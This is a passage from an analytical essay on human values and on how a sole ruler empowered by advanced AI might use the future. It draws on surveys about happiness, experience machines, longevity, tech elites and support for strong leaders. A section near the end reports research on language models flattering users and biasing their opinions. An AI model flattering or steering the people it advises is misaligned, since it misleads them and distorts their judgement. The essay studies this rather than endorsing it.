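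Germany and Bhutan are extremes. Krys and colleagues also report a gap of nearly two standard deviations between northwestern Europe and the rest of the world. They calculated it from the spread of country averages, which is usually much narrower than the spread of individual answers, so the answers of people in the two groups probably overlap much more than the figure suggests.

Germany's results also differ between the two studies. It is near the top in one but has the fifth-lowest average of the 27 countries in the other, well below Indonesia. Differences between the questions may explain part of this. A person can be completely satisfied with a life that includes grief, so a German could think the ideal life is very satisfying and still not want uninterrupted happiness. People may also expect more of a perfect person than they want for themselves.

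Some people want only modest happiness because of what they believe happiness leads to. Krys and colleagues cite research on people who are wary of happiness because they think misfortune follows it or that it makes a person worse. If a ruler's AI could reliably prevent the misfortune, people who fear it might want more happiness than they do now, but people who think the best life contains some sorrow would not.

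### Happy, meaningful or interesting

The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and his colleagues asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich one. A meaningful life has a purpose and often involves serving others. A psychologically rich life is full of varied and interesting experiences, some of them unpleasant, that change how a person sees things. *A psychologically rich life* (2021) argues that psychologists had neglected this ideal.

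Depending on the country, 50% to 70% of people chose the happy life and 14% to 39% chose the meaningful one, according to Scientific American. Between 7% and 17% chose the psychologically rich life, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Psychologically Rich Life*, which lists the countries as the United States, Germany, Norway, Portugal, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Angola.

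The happy life was the most popular choice in all nine countries. The share of people choosing each life varied so little between countries that country differences can explain at most about 4% of the variation in whether people chose the happy life, and about 8% for the meaningful one. But people within each country disagreed a lot. Even in the country where the happy life was most popular, two random people would both choose it only about half the time.

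Participants had to pick one of the three, though many would presumably be content with a life that had plenty of each. But a ruler who met everyone's needs perfectly would leave people who find meaning in helping others with little to do.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would think it was all really happening. Nozick thought people had good reason to refuse. Many philosophers came to see the thought experiment as a decisive objection to the hedonist theory of wellbeing.

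Experimenters have since tested many versions of the choice. The table gives results from Felipe De Brigard, Dan Weijers, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, and Richard Rowland. The figures come from Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, and Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018).

| The choice | Share choosing the machine (or pill) |
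|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| Enter the machine, in a shorter version of the story | 29% |
| Take a pill that gives pleasure but no false experiences | 53% |
| Stay in the machine, if real life means a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Stay in the machine, if real life means being a millionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| What a stranger should do, if he has spent half his life in the machine and was happier there | 55% |
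| What the stranger should do, if he would be equally happy outside | 10% |
| Enter the machine, in a newer version for American participants | 42% |
| Enter the newer version, if family and friends have already entered their own machines | 68% |

De Brigard reversed Nozick's choice by asking participants to imagine learning that they had been living in the machine all along, and to decide whether to leave. If people turn down Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should also want to leave, yet half chose to stay even when they would have a fortune outside. De Brigard explained this by *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

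Each of his versions had only 24 participants, all students, so the gap between 87% and 50% is a difference of nine people. Participants may also have stayed because of the friends and family they had inside the machine. To test how much relationships matter, Weijers told some participants that everyone they were close to had already entered machines of their own, so they would lose contact with these people whatever they chose. In this group, 68% chose the machine, compared with 42% of those who could stay with their families. Many people seem to value reality in large part for the company of the people they love.

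Weijers also designed a choice with no status quo. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, and has been much happier in the machine. 55% thought Boris should choose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than would enter it in Nozick's original story. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distracting details from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to removing the status quo. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, so the bias could explain more than 12 points. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, though Weijers's earlier paper *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* suggested it might be.

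Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and 73 of 81 participants thought he should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. However, Rowland also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris would lose no happiness by choosing reality, so even someone who thinks reality matters only slightly, or is unsure whether it matters, would choose it.

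The two Boris experiments suggest that most participants valued reality to some extent, but that about half would give it up for a much happier life. Responses to the pill show that people object to more than false experiences. Someone who took it would keep their friends and see the world as it is, but would feel joy that had nothing to do with what was happening, and nearly half of the participants refused it.

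According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the people who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's experiment gave reasons that the story was supposed to rule out, such as the worry that it might break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to their families. In the newer version, participants who had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept the machine, though Weijers hadn't yet corrected for testing many traits. If they mainly wanted to escape their present lives, a ruler might change their answer by providing good treatment.

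Few studies, if any, compare cultures. De Brigard and the early Weijers experiments used students at English-speaking universities, and Rowland recruited through an American website for paid online tasks. The lower ideals for pleasure in East Asia might suggest that fewer people there would enter the machine, but that would need testing before anyone could rely on it.

Status quo bias also weakens Herd's test of a good future, which relies partly on the approval of the people living in it. They may approve of almost any comfortable world they have grown used to, including one they would have rejected beforehand. If a ruler secretly put everyone into machines and told their grandchildren the truth, many of the grandchildren might choose to stay. Their approval would be a good reason not to force them out, but it wouldn't show that the ruler had given the first generation what it wanted.

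### What each ideal would build

Under the hedonic ideal, all that matters is how a life feels, while under the authentic ideal, friendships and achievements also have to be real. A hedonist with linear values would use matter to run as many minds as possible, each with the best experiences it could have, and wouldn't care whether the friends in those experiences existed. A ruler with the authentic ideal would want people to really meet, make discoveries that nobody planted for them, and sometimes fail.

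Suppose a real life contains 70 units of pleasure, a machine life contains 95, and one real life takes the resources of 1,000 machine lives. A hedonist would value those resources at 95,000 units if they ran machine lives and 70 if they supported a real one. To him, a universe of real people would have less than 0.1% of the value it could have had, even if everyone in it were happy. He would also think all their failures and grief were avoidable.

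How much the other side loses depends on how they value reality. Suppose one woman treats reality as a bonus worth 30 units. She scores a real life at 100 and a machine life at 95, so she would refuse the machine for herself. But if her values are linear, she would still prefer 1,000 machine lives to one real life, and as a ruler she would build the same universe as the hedonist. Another woman thinks pleasure has value only if it is a response to something real. She scores every machine life at zero, so the hedonist's universe is worthless to her. She might even score it below zero, because everyone in it is deceived.

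Both women would refuse Nozick's machine, so his thought experiment doesn't reveal the difference between them. MacAskill's fear that a future built on a slightly different ideal would lose most of its value fits the second woman's view much better than the first's. The share of people who refuse the machine in experiments therefore doesn't show how many would find a hedonist's universe worthless.

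Without linear values, a ruler could satisfy both sides by offering the machine to anyone who wants it and leaving everyone else alone. Some people who refuse a private machine might accept a simulated world shared with real friends. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports that some people who refuse the machine would advise a stranger to enter it permanently, so refusing it doesn't always mean wanting to keep others out. But a ruler who was sure that only feelings matter, or that a simulated life is wasted, might not offer a choice.

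### Longer lives

Advanced AI might also fulfil some of today's hopes and fears about technology, including very long lives. Hornsey and colleagues asked people how long they would like to live if they kept ageing normally, and how long if a pill gave them eternal youth. The median answer with normal ageing was 90 years. With the pill, the median in the first study rose only to 120, and 29% wanted to live forever. In both studies, the median with the pill was 100 years in the countries with more moderate ideals and 150 in the others.

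The pill removes frailty, probably the most obvious harm of a very long life, but most people still set a limit on how long they want to live. They may have expected other harms that a ruler could also prevent, such as boredom or outliving their friends, or they may think a good life should end. We can't tell from their answers which reasons they had.

The answers for single countries are unreliable. The Peruvian median with the pill was 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second, while the Chinese median fell from about 200 to 120. A few people changing their answer from 120 to "forever" can change a median a lot, so these medians are weak evidence that Peruvians value long life more than the Chinese do.

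Even people who want to live forever don't necessarily have linear values. Someone who wants one human-sized life for as long as the stars burn needs only a tiny part of a galaxy. If they also want more copies of themselves, or a faster and larger mind every century, they may never have enough. These answers suggest that most people's wishes for their own lives would be easy to satisfy, which supports Herd and Habryka, provided the ruler wants to satisfy them. They also suggest that most people would trade away distant galaxies for little in return, as Forethought hopes, unless they want those galaxies for some purpose beyond their own lives.

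### For yourself and for society

People may want a technology for themselves but think it would be bad for everyone to have it, or the reverse. The Pew Research Center has asked about both. The figures below come from *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) and *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) and cover only Americans.

| Technology | Would want it | Good for society | Bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|
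| Treatments that let people live to 120 | 38% | 41% | 51% |
| A brain chip that improves thinking | 20% | 13% | 56% |
| Gene editing that greatly reduces a baby's risk of serious disease | 48%, for their own baby | 30% | 30% |

The rows for the brain chip and gene editing leave out many people who weren't sure about the effect on society. Still, more people would use gene editing for their own baby than think its widespread use would be good. If each family decides for itself, a society can end up with a technology that most of its members didn't say was good, perhaps because parents fear their child would fall behind without it. A sole ruler could prevent this, but he could also impose the technology on everyone or keep it for himself.

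Americans also misjudged what others wanted. Only 38% wanted the treatments that would let them live to 120, but 68% thought most other people would. A ruler who wanted to please his subjects might make the same mistake if he guessed what they wanted instead of asking them.

Some of the opposition concerns harms that abundance could remove. In the 2013 survey, about two thirds of Americans thought that longer lives would strain natural resources, and a similar share thought that only the rich would get the treatments. But 58% also called the treatments fundamentally unnatural, and cheaper medicine or more resources would not address that objection. In the later survey, 59% said that brain chips would be more acceptable if people could switch the effects on and off, and 53% said the same about chips that didn't require surgery. A person can find something more acceptable and still reject it,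 so these figures overstate how many people would change their minds.

Gene editing is one of the few enhancement technologies with comparable survey data from many countries. Pew surveyed 20 countries or territories in 2019 and 2020. In the median country, 70% of people thought changing a baby's genes was appropriate for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 14% thought it was appropriate for making the baby more intelligent.

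The two uses could carry the same medical risks, so the difference must depend on the purpose. But that doesn't prove that people reject higher intelligence as an ideal. Some may accept a dangerous treatment for a sick child but not for a healthy one, and they would stop objecting if AI made the procedure safe. Others think parents have no right to choose their children's abilities, and would object even if it were safe.

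India was an exception, with nearly two thirds of people approving of editing genes for intelligence. Yet in both of Hornsey and colleagues' studies, Indian participants chose a lower IQ for themselves, on average, than participants from any other country. The samples were different, and people who want a modest IQ for themselves may still want a higher one for their children. We can't tell from how much of a good people want for themselves whether they would accept a technology that provides it.

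### Copied minds and distant worlds

Mind uploading would copy or move a person's mind into a computer. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues studied reactions to it in four studies with 952 participants. People who cared about purity and were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more. People who were anxious about death, or who condemned suicide, were more accepting of it. Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval, although this may only mean that people who like such ideas read more about them.

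The link with purity suggests that some of the opposition is to uploading itself, since better engineering wouldn't make it feel less impure. Nations differ so much on purity that attitudes to uploading might also vary more between countries than most other attitudes do. But Laakasuo and colleagues compared people with different traits, not representative samples of different nations.

The link with anxiety about death probably depends on whether people think the upload would still be them. The philosopher Ben Bramble similarly thought the experience machine might kill the person who entered it and replace their consciousness with somebody else's. If a ruler uploaded everyone to save resources, people who thought uploading preserved them might be delighted with the longer life, but people who thought it destroyed them would consider it mass murder. The uploads could report being happy, but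 that wouldn't prove the second group wrong.

Public opinion on space settlement is poorly measured. In a 2023 Pew survey of Americans, 60% said monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA, but only 11% said so about sending astronauts to Mars. Respondents were judging how a government agency should spend its effort today, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would want once machines could do the work.

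Someone who sees no point in going to Mars might be either an easygoer or a rival in Forethought's model, and his answer about Mars wouldn't show which. An easygoer wouldn't mind if others filled distant galaxies with happy people, while a rival would give up resources to keep other worlds empty.

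## How far technology founders and AI experts differ from the public

A single decider would most likely be the head of an AI company or a government, perhaps acting with a few close associates. Researchers have probably never asked these candidates how they would use distant galaxies. But surveys have covered the wider groups they come from, and some of the candidates have described the future they want.

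### Technology entrepreneurs

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports a February 2017 survey of American technology entrepreneurs. The researchers picked founders and chief executives at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of those approached, 691 (16%) answered, and the analysis leaves out 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. The typical respondent was a millionaire who ran a company with about 100 employees. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 1,152 donors to the two main parties and 1,636 members of the public, about 70 of whom said they were millionaires.

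Three quarters of the entrepreneurs had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. Most favoured redistribution, with 82% supporting universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes and 83% supporting higher taxes on people who earn over a million dollars a year. They were also more globalist than every other group except Democratic donors. Most (56%) wanted more immigration, and 44% thought trade policy should put the wellbeing of people abroad before that of Americans. But they resembled Republican donors on regulation. Most wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers (82%) and wanted unions to lose influence (74%, compared with 33% of Democrats in the public).

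Respondents also chose which of four combinations came closest to their views. The table gives percentages.

| Preferred policy | Entrepreneurs | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats (public) | Republicans (public) | Millionaires (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribute and regulate tightly | 18 | 63 | 3 | 54 | 29 | 32 |
| Redistribute, don't regulate tightly | 60 | 35 | 21 | 36 | 35 | 30 |
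| Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Neither | 19 | 2 | 75 | 4 | 27 | 29 |

On these figures, a random Republican from the public would choose the same combination as a random entrepreneur 31% of the time and as another random Republican 29% of the time, although only 14% of the entrepreneurs called themselves Republicans.

Self-interest doesn't seem to fully explain the entrepreneurs' opposition to regulation. Of the entrepreneurs, 96% thought it fair for florists to charge more on holidays, when demand is high, while about 60% of both Democrats and Republicans in the public thought it unfair. Broockman and colleagues also surveyed students at Stanford University, which produces many founders. Among the computer science students, 57% wanted redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. The industry may therefore attract people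 who already hold these views.

Redistribution takes some of a powerful person's money, while regulators and unions can overrule his decisions. A ruler with the typical entrepreneur's views might make everyone rich but refuse to let anyone else decide how to use the galaxies. That would suit people who want little from the future, as Herd and Habryka expect most people do. It would also suit Forethought if the ruler's faith in markets led him to give people galaxies they could trade, but not if he only paid them an income. Support for taxes is also weak evidence of how much a ruler would give away, since a tax makes other rich people pay too.

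The survey is old, and most of its respondents ran companies far smaller than today's leading AI developers. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the county containing most of Silicon Valley had swung eight points towards Donald Trump in the 2024 election but still leaned Democratic. A later Fortune (2025) article described chief executives, investors and founders as increasingly conservative or libertarian, while many of their workers remained liberal. If that is right, surveys of workers may be a less reliable guide to their bosses' views than they used to be.

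*The high-tech elite?* (Gilad Be'ery and Dmitry Epstein, 2025) used the European Social Survey and Schwartz's value types, and found that European tech workers put more weight than the public on openness to change, individualism and universalism, and less on tradition. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* (2025), this pattern is clearest among software developers, while other tech workers have more in common with managers and professionals. Part of the difference may arise because many tech workers are young, well-educated and affluent men.

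### People who work on AI

Several surveys have put the same questions to AI specialists and to the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 US-based experts who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in 2024 and compared them with the British public. The researchers worked in 92 countries, but the questionnaire was only in English. A much smaller survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), covered 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* compared 582 AI researchers with 825 American adults.

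| Statement | AI specialists | Public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% | McClain and colleagues |
| The government may regulate AI too little (a bigger worry than too much) | 56% | about 60% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Companies may train AI on copyrighted work without consent | 31% | 4% | Loakman and Lin |
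| Developers should never build AI that has experiences | 17% | 41% | *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* |
| AI that has experiences should have rights to such things as energy and updates | 35% | 49% | *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* |

The largest gaps are mostly about what AI will do. Two people with the same ideal can disagree about whether AI will help achieve it. Experts also have more to gain, with 76% expecting AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked about harms, researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

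The last two rows of the table come closer to showing a difference in ideals. Researchers are more willing than the public to create minds that can feel, but less willing to give those minds a claim on resources. A ruler drawn from AI research might therefore be more likely to fill galaxies with digital minds and less likely to guarantee them what they need. Both groups were divided over whether to protect such minds for their own sake, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

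Researchers' views on who should decide are mixed. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that machine-learning researchers trusted international organisations more than the American public did. But the fuller results of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, published by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, show that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which presumably means after most of the important design choices have been made. Only about 4% of researchers named the concentration of power as their single greatest worry about AI.

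Experts also differ among themselves. Among the experts McClain and colleagues surveyed, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Three quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so neither survey shows what staff at the leading AI companies think. Executives may be more optimistic than the experts. Quartz reports a poll in which 93% of corporate leaders, 80% of investors and 58% of the public expected AI to be good for society overall. The public's answers vary a lot with the country and the wording of the question. In a 2026 British poll reported by King's College London, only 24% agreed that AI is positive for humanity.

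### What founders say they want

None of these surveys asked about the far future, but several founders have discussed it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that humans might fade away after creating digital intelligence or merge with it, and that a merge was probably the best case. Elon Musk wants to settle Mars and has said that merging with AI is a long-term aim of Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Only a fifth of Americans told Pew they would want a brain chip that improves thinking.

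Others have emphasised longer lives or larger populations. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could help double the human lifespan to about 150 years. The investor Peter Thiel said in 2009 that he opposed the idea that everyone must die. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said in 2019 that the solar system could support a trillion people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called the Earth underpopulated and hoped for 50 billion people on it and many more on other planets.

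The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres see a common ideology behind such hopes. In a 2024 paper, they grouped transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and that their vision of a technological utopia drives the race to build AI with general abilities. Ozy Brennan replied in the magazine *Asterisk* that the label lumps together people who disagree about a lot. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes compared the argument to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that transhumanism also has a left-wing tradition.

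The critics of the label seem right that people interested in the far future can want very different things from it. According to the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Google's co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and he accused Musk of speciesism for putting humans first. Founders also disagree about whether digital minds could matter morally. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* cites Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, as calling research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". Suleyman might think that the digital minds in a future designed by Page didn't matter morally, and Page might consider a future designed by Suleyman nearly empty. Gebru and Torres could still be right that the movements share a history and that the public had no part in choosing the movements'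 goals.

Someone with a grand vision doesn't necessarily have linear values. A trillion people would be about 125 times today's population, but they would all fit in one solar system. If Bezos wanted only that, he would be an easygoer in Forethought's model and might trade away the distant galaxies for very little.

We can't tell from these quotations how common any ideal is among founders. Journalists repeat the most striking remarks, founders have investors and recruits to impress, and most founders have said little about the far future. Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers ask everyone the same question and count the answers. But if anyone gains sole control of advanced AI, it will probably be one of a handful of people, so a sincere statement from one of them could be more informative than the average view of 600 founders of small companies.

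In *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) identified 30 of the 100 richest people in technology in 2017 who had verified Twitter accounts in English, and compared almost 50,000 of their tweets with the same number from ordinary American users. They also analysed the websites of 60 foundations and 17 pledges to give away at least half of a fortune. The tech elite expressed a more meritocratic outlook than ordinary users. The tech elite also often promised to make the world a better place, but so did other extremely rich people.

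The method counts words and ignores their context, and public relations staff may have written some of the texts. Still, a meritocratic outlook could matter a great deal. In the earlier example, the ruler thinks the builders of AI have earned 99% of the galaxies, which leaves everyone else with a fortieth of a galaxy each.

### Who reaches the top

People with some personalities may be more likely to gain power than others. Emily Grijalva and colleagues (2015) combined earlier studies and found that *narcissism*, a trait that includes self-importance and a need for admiration, had a correlation of about 0.16 with becoming a leader and almost none with being an effective one. Narcissists seemed more likely to become leaders because they were more outgoing. In a similar analysis, Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019) found a correlation of only about 0.07 between psychopathic tendencies,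 such as callousness and impulsiveness, and becoming a leader.

Such weak correlations hardly matter when a firm picks a team leader, but they could matter more for a position that one person in a million reaches. If these tendencies and success both follow bell curves, and the correlations hold even at the highest levels of success, people in the top millionth for success would average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean for narcissism. About four in five of them would be more narcissistic than the average person. They would average only 0.35 standard deviations above the mean for psychopathic tendencies, and about 2.4% of them would be among the most psychopathic 1% of the population.

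These figures fit fairly well with Herd's expectation that few rulers would want others to suffer, but they weaken the case for relying on a rare altruist. If psychopathic tendencies were simply a lack of concern for others, only about 1 in 44,000 of these leaders would be as altruistic as the top 1 in 10,000 of the population.

The true effect could be larger or smaller, because the meta-analyses mostly cover students and managers, and seizing a country requires actions that a manager's job doesn't. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros (2020) used experts' ratings of political leaders around the world and found that autocrats scored higher than other leaders on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. But the experts knew how these leaders had behaved in office, so their ratings may partly reflect behavior that power made possible.

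People's ambitions may also affect who becomes powerful. Someone with diminishing values has less reason to seek a second billion dollars, so the people who do seek it may more often have linear values, selfish or altruistic. Nobody has tested whether this happens. If bodhisattvas and rivals each made up 1 in 100 of the likely deciders instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected value of a one-actor future in Forethought's model would rise from 0.01% to 1%.

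### Heads of government

A head of government could gain sole control by taking over a company's AI or using a national project. Few heads of government answer researchers' questionnaires, so most of the evidence is about legislators. Noam Lupu and Zach Warner (2022) compared the views of legislators and citizens in 52 countries and found that legislators were usually closer to affluent citizens than to poor ones.

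Politicians also misjudge what voters want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) found that American state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. So experience in politics might not help a ruler guess what people want.

Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than ordinary citizens to stick with a policy presented as the status quo, and to continue a failing project they had already invested in. Herd expects secure power to improve a ruler's values over time, but a ruler with these habits might defend his first plan for the galaxies long after the reasons for it no longer held. But elected politicians have to justify their policies to voters, so they might become less stubborn once they no longer needed to look consistent.

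None of this describes the leaders of one-party states well. They don't come to power by winning competitive elections, and outsiders can rarely check whether their public statements reflect what they believe.

### Whose values an AI adviser resembles

Whoever decides the future would probably reflect with the help of an AI adviser, and today's language models give answers closer to those of some populations than others. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Henrich and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models. The more culturally distant a country was from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (r = −0.70).

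Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) tested five OpenAI models. By default, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They leaned towards *self-expression values*, the World Values Survey's term for a cluster of tolerance, personal autonomy and participation. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as an average person from a particular country, their answers moved closer to that country's for 71 to 81% of countries. So a ruler who thought to ask could get a different outlook from a model.

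A model's survey answers are not stable evidence of how it would advise anyone. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that small changes in question format could considerably change the results of such tests. Most of this research also used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may lean differently.

Even a slight bias in an adviser could matter over centuries of conversation. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a writing assistant that favoured one side, and this affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards. Even an honest adviser could influence a ruler in the same way. If it favoured autonomy and tolerance, a Swede might think reflection had improved a conservative ruler, while an Egyptian who shared the ruler's original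 values might think the adviser had talked him out of them.

The adviser might also just agree with him. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated its answers more highly. A ruler who chose his adviser by how helpful it seemed might therefore choose one that flatters him, although Herd expects him to see through the flattery.

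A shared adviser would also weaken Forethought's case for having many powerholders, since it could make their values more alike. In the earlier example, with 1 bodhisattva and 1 rival per 10,000 people, the expected value would fall from 43% to about 1% if 10,000 powerholders all consulted a few similar models and ended up in 100 like-minded blocs.

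## Whether people want a single strong ruler

Some people would object to a sole ruler no matter how good the ruler's advisers were. Others tell pollsters they would welcome a leader with few limits on his power.

### Support for strong leaders

The World Values Survey asks people to rate several ways of governing their country, including a strong leader "who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". About 38% called this very or fairly good during the 1990s, according to Voxdash. The answer counts in IHSN's survey catalogue also give 38% for 2005 to 2009. For the latest complete round, Democracy Digest quotes 52%. Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world* reports that The Economist, which also used the European Values Study, put support at more than two fifths. Each round covers a different list of countries, so the size of the rise is uncertain.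 But The Economist found that support for autocrats grew in most parts of the world, and grew least in healthy democracies.

Few results from the new round are out yet. In Greece, 17.7% favoured a strong leader in 2025, about twice the share in 2017, according to diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026). Nine in ten Greeks also called democracy a good way of governing.

Pew Research Center asked a similar question in 24 countries in 2023, but Pew's version describes a strong leader who makes decisions without interference from parliament or the courts, and it doesn't mention elections. The table shows the result for the median country, from *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* (2024).

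| Who decides | Share calling it a good way to govern |
|---|---|
| Elected representatives | 77% |
| Citizens, by voting directly on major issues | 70% |
| Experts | 58% |
| A strong leader | 26% |
| The military | 15% |

Two thirds of Indians and about half of Indonesians supported rule by a strong leader, while in Canada and most of Europe at least half of people called it a very bad way to govern. Support had risen since 2017 in eight of the 22 countries with earlier figures and fallen in four (Hungary, Israel, Italy and Sweden). It rose most in Mexico, according to VOA. Support for rule by experts rose in most countries.

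Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) combines the answers on rule by a strong leader and rule by the military. The share of people who liked either form of government ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. At those rates, a random Swede and a random Indian would disagree 79% of the time, compared with 15% for two Swedes and 26% for two Indians.

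Less educated people were more likely to favour a strong leader in 15 of the 24 countries, and poorer people in 11. In Britain, 47% of people with below-median incomes supported a strong leader or military rule, compared with 27% of the rest. Age mattered in only a few countries. Americans under 30 were more supportive than those over 65 (38% against 26%), but in Greece, Japan and South Korea older people were more supportive.

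### Backing democracy and a strong leader

Many people endorse democracy and its alternatives at the same time. Pew Research Center's *Globally, Broad Support for Representative and Direct Democracy* (2017), which reports an earlier survey of 38 countries, classifies people as "committed democrats" if they supported government by elected representatives and rejected rule by experts, a strong leader or the military. Only 23% of people in the median country met this definition. About twice as many supported government by elected representatives and at least one of the alternatives.

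One explanation is that people mean different things by democracy. In its 2010 to 2014 round, the World Values Survey asked people to rate how essential various features were to democracy, from 1 to 10. Some were liberal, such as free elections, civil liberties and equal rights for women. Others were authoritarian, such as religious authorities having the last word on the law, the army taking over from an incompetent government, and people obeying their rulers. *Democracy Misunderstood* (Welzel and Kirsch, 2017) found that the two sets of answers were largely independent, so someone who considers free elections essential may consider obedience essential too. A person who thinks democracy means choosing a ruler and then obeying him can support both democracy and a strong leader without contradiction.

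Differences between countries accounted for 25% of the variation in the authoritarian answers, about as much as for views on abortion, but only 14% of the variation in the liberal ones. This may explain why 80 to 90% of people support democracy in some countries that have never had much of it. *Democracy Confused* adds that many people under undemocratic governments believe they already live in a democracy. In *Under the Veil of Democracy*, Chapman, Hanson and colleagues found that people who define democracy by elections and civil liberties support it more than others do.

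Welzel and Kirsch call the authoritarian answers misunderstandings of democracy, though they argue that people give them sincerely and not out of fear. But someone who sincerely thinks good government requires obedience has a different ideal of government, even if he wrongly calls it democracy, and a future decided by one actor might suit him well.

Different definitions of democracy can't explain everything, because Pew's question specifies a system in which elected representatives make the law. In Vietnam, 87% approved of that system and 70% approved of military rule, according to Brewminate (2026), so at least 57% approved of both. Respondents rated each system separately, so they could approve of several, and their answers don't show which they would choose if they could have only one. When Pew asked people in the same 24 countries what would improve their democracy, at most 1% in any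 country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic.

### One's own kind of leader

People who want a strong leader usually have a certain kind of leader in mind. Pew Research Center's *Republicans Now Are More Open to the Idea of Expanding Presidential Power* (2019) compares Americans' answers to the same question before and after Donald Trump replaced Barack Obama. Between 2016 and 2017, the share of Democrats who thought it too risky to give presidents more power rose from 66% to 87%, while the share of Republicans who thought so fell from 82% to 65%.

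In a 2026 poll, 37% of Americans agreed that Trump was a strong leader who should get the power he needed, and 58% agreed that he was a potentially dangerous dictator. Common Dreams' *Nearly 60% of Americans See Trump as 'Potentially Dangerous Dictator'* (2026) reports that 90% of Democrats but 20% of Republicans held the second view. Most supporters of a strong leader would presumably object to one from the opposing party, and even more to one from a rival country. The survey questions are about governing "this country", so an Indian who answers yes hasn't agreed to a Chinese or American ruler of the world.

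Someone who favours a strong leader in these surveys also hasn't accepted a ruler whom nobody can remove. Pew's wording leaves open whether voters could dismiss the leader. The World Values Survey's wording describes a leader who doesn't have to bother with elections, but war or revolt can still remove a dictator, and dictators eventually die. *Ipsos Poll Finds 18% of U.S. Adults Favor Authoritarian Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that only 18% of Americans favoured a government whose leaders had little accountability and no set time limit in office. Three years earlier, at least a quarter had favoured Pew's strong leader. A ruler with superintelligent advisers and perhaps centuries in power would be harder to remove than any these respondents have known, so the 52% figure probably greatly overstates how many people would welcome one.

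### Giving government decisions to AI

A few polls cover handing power to a machine instead of a person. A quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019).

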